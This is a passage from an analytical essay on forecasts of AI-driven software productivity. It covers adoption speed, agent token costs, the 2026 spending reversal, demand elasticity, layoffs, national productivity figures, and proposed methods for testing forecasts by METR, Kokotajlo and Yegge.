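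Companies may also slow down on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and other companies have not stopped.

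Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This part of the announcement matters more to most programmers because, if other companies did the same, progress inside the laboratories could continue at full speed while everyone else kept using the models of late 2026.

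## How fast companies can adopt the tools and use the extra software

Even after a model goes on sale, it changes little until companies buy it, let it work on their code and learn how to use it. A programmer can start using an agent in a day, but reorganising a company around agents may take years. Customers then have to find a use for the extra software.

### Where the time goes

Before adopting a tool, a company usually needs a contract and a budget, then approval from its lawyers and security staff. How long this takes varies from company to company, as Chen and Stratton noted. The security staff have good reason to be slow, because agents read the company's code and run commands on its computers. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) admitted that he and many others ran agents "practically as root" (with full control of the machine) and thought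 a security disaster was due.

Once a company has approved an agent, its programmers can adopt it quickly. Au's *Does AI save costs?* reports that the share of Uber's engineers using Claude Code rose from 32% to 84% in a few months, after the company ranked them by how much they used it. By OpenAI's own count, the share of all its staff using Codex rose from about 40% in August 2025 to nearly 98%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*.

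More advanced uses of agents spread more slowly. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, 19% of weekly users at "frontier" firms use skills (reusable instructions for a kind of task), compared with 3% at typical firms.

Few companies seem to leave agents working on their own. If agents ran around the clock, Sunday would account for a seventh of the week's use, or about 14%. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business payment card company Ramp, found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (2026) that Sunday's share among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work. Fleets of agents like Yegge's would produce a much larger Sunday share.

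### What happened with electric motors

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories switched to electric power. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. They reached half about two decades later.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. But making these changes often meant building a new factory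 while the old one was still usable.

Manufacturing productivity finally surged in the 1920s. David found that the growth in electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

Software companies could make the transition in much less time than the four decades it took factories, because they don't have to wait for buildings to wear out. Programmers already have the computers they need, they can download new agents, and agents can help rewrite old systems.

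Like an old factory, though, old code can limit the gains from a new technology. At the company that tried to double its pull requests, AI raised output much more in new repositories than in old ones. New firms also have no existing organisation to change. The chief executive of MindFort, a six-person startup, estimated in an interview for *AI token costs are forcing companies to rethink how they hire* (Chandonnet, 2026) that the company would have needed 20 employees to reach its present scale before AI. That would be a 3.3x gain in output per employee, though nobody can check what it would have done without AI.

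### When the next tool arrives too soon

A company may not have learned to use one tool well before a better one replaces it. Suppose a team needs a year to get the full benefit of a tool, and the benefit grows steadily from zero. If the team switches tools every six months and starts from scratch each time, it gets only a quarter of the full benefit on average. If half of what it has learned carries over at each switch, the average eventually rises to three quarters.

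Better models should cause less disruption than Yegge's waves, each of which changes how people work. A programmer can switch to a new model in Claude Code with one command and keep working in much the same way, while moving from one agent to a team of agents requires new habits and new rules for review.

Slow adoption does not by itself slow the growth of a company's gain from AI. If the gain doubles every five months, as in Kokotajlo's forecast, a company that stays a year behind the leader gets about a fifth of the leader's gain, but its gain grows at the same rate. Its gain grows more slowly only while the company falls further behind. A late adopter that skips a stage, going straight from code completion to agents, may get several years of improvement at once, so its productivity can jump even if the technology improved smoothly.

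### What a developer's agents cost

AI companies charge for each *token* a model reads or writes. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. According to Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, Claude Code cost an average of $6 per developer per day in mid-2025, or $50 to $60 a month. By August 2026 Anthropic put the average for large companies at about $13 per active day, or $150 to $250 a month. The monthly cost rose faster than the daily cost, which suggests that people used the agent on more days.

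AI spending varies widely between companies and can rise quickly within one. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that in June 2026 the median firm spent $11.38 a month per employee, including non-programmers. The figure was $611 for the top 10% of firms and $7,450 for the top 1%. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents cost almost nothing in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August, according to a chart that Willison describes. He guesses that early access to GPT-6 Astra caused the steep rise from late July.

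To see when such spending pays off, take an engineer who costs $300,000 a year, the middle of the range that one founder gave to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*:

| Agent costs | Per year | Extra value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $200 a month, about the Claude Code average | $2,400 | 0.8% |
| $2,000 a month, the top of Uber's range | $24,000 | 8% |
| $600 a day, the median OpenAI researcher | $150,000 | 50% |

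Researchers have measured gains of 20% to 50% when programmers adopt agents. If the extra work were as valuable as the rest, gains of that size would easily cover the first two amounts but barely cover the third. Many developers cost far less than $300,000, so justifying the same bill for them would take a larger percentage gain.

*Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone* (Hale, 2026) reports a forecast that AI coding costs will overtake developers' salaries by 2028. Spending of $200 a month would have to rise about 60-fold to match a salary of $150,000. That seems unlikely for the average developer, though some heavy users already spend close to that amount.

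### Why bills rise while prices fall

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

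None of those tests measures programming. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which included software engineering, found that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. Two readers of the Epoch article gave further reasons to expect smaller savings in practice. One pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors pay part of the price. The other noted that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person's approval, and the cost of these probably falls much more slowly.

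At Epoch's rate, work that costs $200 today would cost about $15 in a year. But people also move to better models, give agents longer tasks and run several at once. Anthropic says a team of agents can use about seven times as many tokens as a single session. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* found that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold from January 2025 to January 2026, so growth in usage far outweighed the fall in prices.

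The average price customers pay has fallen far more slowly than the price of a fixed capability. It fell 41% between March and September 2026, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, whereas Epoch's rate for a fixed capability implies a fall of about 72% in six months.

### The surge and reversal of spring 2026

Business Insider's series "The Great Coding Reset" traced a sudden change in companies' attitudes. In early May 2026, many companies were still encouraging *tokenmaxxing*, or using as many tokens as possible, and some published rankings of their employees. Max Kan, an AI spending analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that $10,000 worth of tokens could probably double the productivity of an employee who earned $100,000.

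Within weeks, companies were setting limits. Uber had used up its AI budget for the year by April, and its chief operating officer said it was hard to connect the spending to more useful features for customers. Amazon shut down its ranking, and Coinbase and Walmart capped usage. The software company Pylon set limits for some non-technical staff when it faced a bill of $1.4 million. On 1 June GitHub Copilot began charging by usage, and Quartz reports that one user's bill rose from about $50 to $3,000.

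Microsoft also began to cancel most of its Claude Code licences, although its own researchers had found that early adopters merged more pull requests with agents. Cost may not have been the only reason, since Microsoft sells a competing tool. Still, a company may stop paying for a tool even when it brings a measurable gain.

Companies were turning against unlimited AI budgets but kept spending on AI. Chandonnet reports that technology and media companies still spent 13% more per employee in May than in April. The top 1% of firms cut spending by nearly 10% in August, but Ramp warns that summer holidays and lower prices may explain the drop. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that total spending had reached a new peak by October, though it was up only 1.65% from the previous month. At that rate, spending would grow 22% in a year, compared with the 13-fold rise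 in the year to January.

The episode suggests that a company can raise AI use within weeks by rewarding it, but needs longer to learn which uses are worth the money. Kobie (2026), in *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated that neither the developer role nor*, reports that Amazon was still working on this in October, when it told engineers that not every task needs AI. Limits on AI use can also make it more productive per dollar if people first stop using it for the least useful work.

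### Whether the world wants ten times as much software

Willison expects one of two outcomes by early 2029. If demand for software doesn't grow much, programmers' skills will lose most of their value, and programmers may have to live on a tenth of their incomes. If cheaper software brings ten times the demand, their skills will become more valuable than ever. In January 2026 he hoped for the second outcome and felt things were heading that way.

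The second outcome is an example of the *Jevons paradox*. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Whether this happens with software depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the price changes by a factor P, and ε stays constant, then

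quantity bought = P^(−ε) and total spending = P^(1−ε).

A tenfold price cut means P = 0.1:

| Elasticity of demand | Software bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 0.32x |
| 1 | 10x | 1x |
| 1.5 | 32x | 3.2x |

If each developer also produces ten times as much, the number of developers needed changes by the same factor as spending, so an elasticity above 1 means more developer jobs.

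Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, predicts that most AI use will go to work that nobody does today, such as software projects that would otherwise never have started (quoted by Willison). Voss goes further and assumes that demand has no practical limit. A program for five people can be worth building if it costs $500 instead of $50,000.

The extra programs are worth less than the ones people already pay for. Someone has to install them, learn them and keep the data safe, and a dentist's staff, for example, have no more time for this than before, so ten times as much software may bring far less than ten times the benefit.

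In *Jevons Inversion*, davidsj argues that demand for software may grow very quickly without creating more work for today's software engineers, because much of the new software will come from people who don't think of themselves as engineers.

Both of Willison's outcomes could also happen at once, to different skills. Suppose coding is 35% of the cost of software and becomes ten times cheaper, so the total cost falls by only about 32%. With an elasticity of 1.5, people then buy 1.8 times as much software. Total human work rises by about 20%, but the work of writing code falls by about 82%. In this example, developers who only write code lose most of their market, while demand grows for those who can do the other work.

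### What layoffs and hiring show so far

Several companies have blamed layoffs on AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor found other causes in every software case they examined. Block credited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. One of its data scientists reported only "very limited gains in productivity". Snap cut about 1,000 jobs after an activist investor demanded savings. The press linked 3,000 job cuts at Intuit to AI, but Intuit's chief executive said AI had nothing to do with them.

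Surveys support their suspicion. In one, 59% of US hiring managers admitted that they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble. In another, 21% of more than 1,000 executives worldwide had made large staff cuts because of what they expected AI to do, but only 2% had done so because of AI they had already put to use.

New York State asks companies that report mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers. Companies report this themselves and may not want the attention, so the true number could be higher.

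Counting layoffs would miss most of the effect, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue. A company that needs fewer people can hire more slowly and keep those who know its systems. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than the pre-pandemic trend predicts, mostly because companies hired fewer people. The report names AI as a possible cause, but white-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, long before agents worked well, so AI probably isn't the only cause.

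Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, studied more than 21,000 US firms and found that those that adopted AI increased employment by 10%, including in entry-level jobs. This may be because growing firms are more likely to buy new tools, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is already replacing large numbers of workers at the firms that use it. Chen and Stratton detected no change in engineering jobs.

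### What national productivity figures can rule out

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). This growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so it shows no sign of accelerating.

Software developers are too small a part of the economy for a moderate gain in their productivity to be visible in national figures. If a group accounts for a share s of output and becomes g times as productive, national productivity rises by roughly s × ln g. Suppose developers account for 2% of output. If they became 1.3 times as productive in a year, that would add about 0.5 percentage points, which could easily be hard to distinguish from normal variation. A fivefold gain would add 3.2 points, more than the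 entire 2.1%.

A fivefold rise in one year across the profession is therefore unlikely, at least for software that companies sell. The figures are weaker evidence about software that companies write for themselves, because statisticians value it mainly by what it cost to make. If a bank's developers produce twice as much for the same pay, measured output may not change until the new software helps the bank serve more customers or do the same work in fewer hours.

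That can take years, as it did in the factories. Meanwhile, training and reorganising count as hours worked but produce little that statisticians measure. The national figures can rule out a large benefit to the whole economy so far, but some software teams could still have doubled their output.

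## How to test the forecasts

National statistics are too coarse to separate the forecasts, so the tests have to come from software teams and from the AI companies. A forecast can fail such a test only if it gives a number, a date and a kind of uplift. Most of the rows below need an assumption to supply one of the three:

| Forecast | What the number measures | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2031 |
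|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yegge's waves, continued at one a year | Output per developer, compared with the end of 2026 | 5x | 25x | 3,125x |
| Kokotajlo's inputs of August 2026 | Coding uplift at a leading AI company | 10x | Coding fully automated | Coding fully automated |
| AI Futures Project's revision of November 2026 | Whether a Superhuman AI Researcher exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Growth expected in METR's survey | Value uplift, as people report it | 3.0x | 3.7x | 7.2x |
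| One large change | Total output compared with no AI, if coding was 35% of the work | At most 1.5x | At most 1.5x | At most 1.5x |

The first row extends Yegge's schedule, which ends in 2026. The second row starts from an uplift of 2x in August 2026. The gain (uplift minus 1) then doubles 3.2 times in 16 months and reaches 9.2. The fourth row starts from the 2.5x that METR's respondents expected for March 2027, with growth continuing at 25% a year.

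The last row works as a test only if someone fixes coding's share of the work, here 35%, in advance. Otherwise, a team that reaches 2.5x can always say that coding must have been at least 60% of its work. The share also has to describe the work before AI, so most teams must get it from old records. Anthropic's scenario of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 isn't in the table because it has no date, so no result could count against it yet.

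### Why 10x and 3x can both be right

METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and changing code, which takes five hours per change. AI then cuts a code change to one hour. The engineer used to finish 4 documents and 0.8 of a change per day, and now finishes 4 of each. Four different figures describe this one person:

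- Coding uplift is 5x.
- Speed uplift on the new day's tasks is 3x, because they would have taken 24 hours without AI.
- Value uplift is 2.2x, if value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of changes.
- Speed uplift on the old day's tasks is 1.7x, because they would now take 4.8 hours.

The forecasts in the table can be compatible in the same way. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, a coding uplift of 10x gives a value uplift of 3.2x to someone whose job was half coding. The value uplift is only 1.5x if coding was 35% of the job and extra code cannot replace any other work. So at the end of 2027, Kokotajlo could be right about coding, METR's respondents about value, and those who believe in a cap about total output at many companies. To test the forecasts, researchers would have to measure both coding uplift and total output for the same people, because the forecasters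 disagree about how fast coding uplift grows and how much it raises total output.

Value is the hardest of these to measure, but the two speed figures put limits on it. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models a person who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to produce the most value. That person's value uplift is at least the speed uplift on the tasks they did before AI and at most the speed uplift on the tasks they do now. A forecast of 3x in value would be wrong if people were only 2x as fast at the tasks they do now. Real people misjudge where AI helps and spend time learning new tools, so the limits are approximate.

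### Telling repeated jumps from smooth growth

Suppose a team's output grows fivefold a year on average. The growth could be smooth, or it could come from a 5x jump every year, here in months 8 and 20. The third row shows one 5x jump followed by growth of 10% a year:

| Month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth | 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| Repeated jumps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
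| One jump | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

A researcher who measured once a year would get 1, 5 and 25 from both smooth growth and repeated jumps. By measuring every three months, the researcher could distinguish the two within the first year, but couldn't distinguish a single jump from the first of many until the second was due. If jumps come about a year apart, that would take at least two years of quarterly measurements.

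Smaller jumps are much harder to detect. METR's second trial shows roughly how noisy such measurements are, even though its results are biased. If its ranges are 95% intervals, two measurements as precise as the one for the ten returning programmers could reveal only a rise larger than about 1.5x. With the precision METR got from the 47 new programmers, the smallest detectable rise is about 1.2x. A series of 1.3x jumps would go undetected in the smaller group and would be easy to confuse with steady growth in the larger one.

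Epoch AI's figures for the Codex team show how a few data points can mislead. Growth in the share of days with more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work looks steady over a year, from 2% to 8%, but sudden between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, when the share rose from 1% to 5%. The initial 2% was also only two days out of 101, with an uncertainty interval from 0.7% to 5.8%.

The jump is also smaller than it looks, because a small rise in typical output can push many more days over a high threshold. The share of days with more than 12 hours' worth of work rose only from 7% to 18% over the same two quarters. If the daily totals follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the two sets of shares imply that a typical day rose about 1.3x, from about 3.8 hours' worth of work to 5.0.

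Averages over a whole company can hide a sudden jump in individual developers' output. If every developer's output doubles on the day they learn to run a team of agents, but they learn on different days over a year, the company's average rises smoothly. Researchers should therefore count the months from when each person starts using a tool rather than from its release, since He and colleagues found that use inside their company began later than each release. Researchers should also measure for at least six months, because some earlier studies reviewed by Murphy-Hill and colleagues found large initial gains that faded after a few months.

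Tests should also identify what causes a jump, because Yegge attributes his waves mainly to new kinds of tool, while the exponential forecast relies on better models. To separate the two, a company could give some teams a new tool, some a new model, some both and some neither. If the gains multiply, a tool that brings 1.5x alone and a model that brings 1.3x alone should bring about 1.95x together.

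### Studies in which nobody has to give up AI

METR's second trial broke down because many programmers would not do half of their tasks without AI. METR has considered shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. The alternative is to compare people who all have AI.

The simplest test is a staggered rollout. A company with 40 teams could give a new agent to ten randomly chosen teams each quarter, while the others kept their old tools. Chen and Stratton had to assume that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike, and the random order would make that assumption unnecessary. But the comparison ends when the last ten teams get the agent, which may be before hidden defects appear. Each rollout also measures only the gain from one tool to the next. To find the total gain over several tools, researchers have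 to multiply these gains, and the error grows with each step. Four steps with an independent error of 10% each give a total error of about 20%.

METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 used the same idea for models. Everyone had AI and worked on the same task, so nobody could skip a task because it would be painful to do by hand. But the pilot used a single task with an easily measured goal, while programmers usually work on many tasks whose goals are harder to measure.

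In a longer test, researchers would ask a new team to build the same project, such as a booking system, every six months. Each team would get the same brief and use the best tools available at the time. The researchers would check whether the software worked by running tests that neither the people nor the agents had seen. They would also record the hours people spent on each activity and the computing cost.

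The cost matters because agents can replace hours of people's work with spending on AI. If the hours fell from 100 to 20 while the AI bill rose from $100 to $8,000, output per person would be five times as high, but at $100 an hour for the people, the system would still cost about $10,000.

Repeated rebuilding would test the cap directly, but it has several weaknesses:

- Teams differ a lot in skill, so one team per round is not enough.
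- A model may have learned from an earlier version if anybody published it.
- If the brief already specifies the program completely, the test leaves out the work of deciding what to build. The team should get a client with a problem instead.
- Passing hidden tests doesn't make code good. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

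The Remote Labor Index is already running a similar test, which measures how often a client would find an AI agent's work on a fixed set of freelance projects at least as good as the human freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index began. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. These agents had better supporting software than the earlier ones, so the rise can't be credited to the models alone.

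Fable 5 completed almost twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8, but when Hua compared the two models in programmers' ordinary work, access to Fable 5 barely changed the share of pull requests that programmers merged. When Fable 5 came back after the suspension, its former users named it in only 27% of their pull requests, compared with 82% before. A test on fixed projects can therefore show a large improvement that doesn't appear in what people produce, at least in the first few weeks.

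Time diaries would help to explain such differences. A program could ask developers at random moments whether they were coding, reviewing, planning or waiting. Kwa suggests measuring how Anthropic's researchers divide their time, to narrow down the elasticity of substitution. By his calculation, an elasticity of 0.5 would mean that they now spend 17% of their time coding, and an elasticity of 2 would mean 83%. However, diaries don't measure the value of the work, and a person who plans one project while agents work on three others is hard to categorize.

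Repeat surveys are cheap, and asking the same people each time keeps a change of respondents from being mistaken for a change in productivity. If people always exaggerate by the same factor, the growth rate will still be roughly right. But the exaggeration may change, and people with little use for AI may stop answering.

METR has tried to check such answers by asking respondents how much pay they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of that month's salary. METR considers this weak evidence of a large gain because employers receive most of the benefit and the answers varied wildly. For a future study, it suggests asking employers instead and taking the tools away from some respondents for a month.

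Agent transcripts record what people actually ask agents to do. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, all from January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, and METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member spent. METR measured that time by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message.

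The results ranged from about 1.5x to 13x per person, but METR treats them as rough upper limits. The AI model's estimates typically differed from people's by a factor of two to three and were usually too high. Transcripts also leave out work done without agents. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as fast overall.

The method could be better at tracking growth in speed than at measuring the speed itself, as long as the same AI model makes the estimates for every period. But the staff member with the highest figure also ran the most agents at once, and METR could not tell whether the extra tasks were worth much. If people gradually give agents less valuable work, the measured speed will rise faster than the value of the work done.

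### Measures that can give the wrong answer

A count of lines of code needs correcting for wordiness and for code that hardly anyone needs. Kwa proposes a lower limit for the value of such code. If agents make people at most 25 times as fast at writing it, and people choose to spend time on it instead of their core work, then it must be worth at least 1/25, or 4%, as much as core code that would take equally long by hand. This limit doesn't hold if people write the code for fun. Suppose the amount of code rises to eight times its earlier level, and half of that total is barely useful. Counting that half at 4% gives a cautious total of about 4.2x.

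The share of code written by AI is even less informative. Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share would probably make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. The share also stops being useful near 100%, because it can't rise much further even if productivity does.

Even data from millions of users can mislead when people change what they choose to do. METR discusses an estimate that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. The calculation multiplies the 11% of work for which people regularly use Claude by the logarithm of a fivefold speedup. It assumes the speedup applies to all the work in each category. But someone who uses Claude to write a memo in a fifth of the time may write many more memos and still do the rest of their writing at the old speed. METR uses the term "Cadillac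 task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it easy.

Defects that appear later can erase an early gain. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) notes that controlled experiments have found short-term gains, while longer studies have found lasting increases in code complexity, maintenance work and warnings from automatic checks. Suppose a feature takes ten hours to write by hand and one hour to repair over the following year. With AI, it takes five hours to write and four to repair. The speed uplift is 2x on the day of release and 1.2x a year later. Every measurement should therefore include a second count at least a year later, so a full result for the end of 2027 will not exist until the end of 2028.

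### Forecasts that already have a deadline

The first useful date is March 2027, when METR wants to survey the same people again and compare their answers with their earlier prediction of a median value uplift of 2.5x. The gain they reported (the uplift minus 1) rose from 0.3 to 1 between March 2025 and March 2026. If it grew by the same factor again, it would reach 3.3 in March 2027, an uplift of 4.3x. A median near 4x would support exponential growth, and one near 2.5x would support slower growth, provided that people exaggerate about as much as before.

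Yegge predicts that by about mid-2027 machines will write all code and engineers will no longer look at it. The prediction is wrong if people at most large companies still review more than a few per cent of pull requests then. In April 2026, people still reviewed 68% of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied, which was unusually keen on AI.

Anthropic's own threshold is a sustained doubling, due to AI, of the overall pace of its AI progress. In July 2026 Kwa guessed that this would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive and could happen within about a year. But he could not check Anthropic's method because the company had not published it.

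*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration METR estimated in the autumn ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when the analysis included other companies' models. Someone who chose the analysis after seeing the results could therefore reach almost any verdict on the threshold. A fair rule would name the benchmarks, the models and the method of calculation in advance.

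The definition of an Automated Coder is hard to test for a different reason. It depends on whether a company would rather lose its human engineers or its AI coding agents, and no company is likely to dismiss all its engineers to find out. An AI company could instead run a month-long contest in which a group of engineers did a random half of the coding jobs without AI and agents did the other half with no human coding. If the agents produced at least as much accepted work as the engineers, they would have reached the milestone. The company would need to pay the engineers well, since METR's programmers were reluctant to work without AI.

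The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median forecasts for eight-hour software tasks will take longer to check, because they fall due in 2028 and 2030. Evaluators will need enough long tasks by then, and Kinniment and colleagues have found that the relevant skills are becoming harder to measure.

### The result that would count most against each forecast

The strongest evidence against repeated jumps would be two new kinds of tool in a row that each raise finished work by less than 1.5x among people who have used them for six months. Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured a 24% rise in merged pull requests from the move to agents at Microsoft, which is already close to one such result, although it covers only the first few months. If a random rollout of agent teams or fleets showed a similar rise by the end of 2028, a forecast of 5x per wave would be hard to defend, though smaller jumps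 could still continue.

The strongest evidence against the exponential forecast would be a coding uplift of still only about 3x at a leading AI company at the end of 2027. The gain would then have taken 16 months to double instead of five. At that pace, Kokotajlo's 20x would come in April 2032, almost four years later than in his August calculation. The November revision is simpler to test because it fails if no Superhuman AI Researcher exists by the end of 2027. There is an exception for a substantial deliberate slowdown, so the forecasters should say now how long a delay must be to count. A six-week pause in training at one company, which they expect to cause a delay of two or three days, should not be enough.

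If the hours spent outside coding also fell by half, that would be strong evidence against the forecast of one large change. In the 100-hour project with coding ten times faster, productivity would then be 2.8 times its original level, far above the cap of 1.5x. The strongest evidence against the forecast would be a series of rebuilt projects in which people spent fewer and fewer hours deciding what to build and checking the result, while the clients were just as satisfied a year later.
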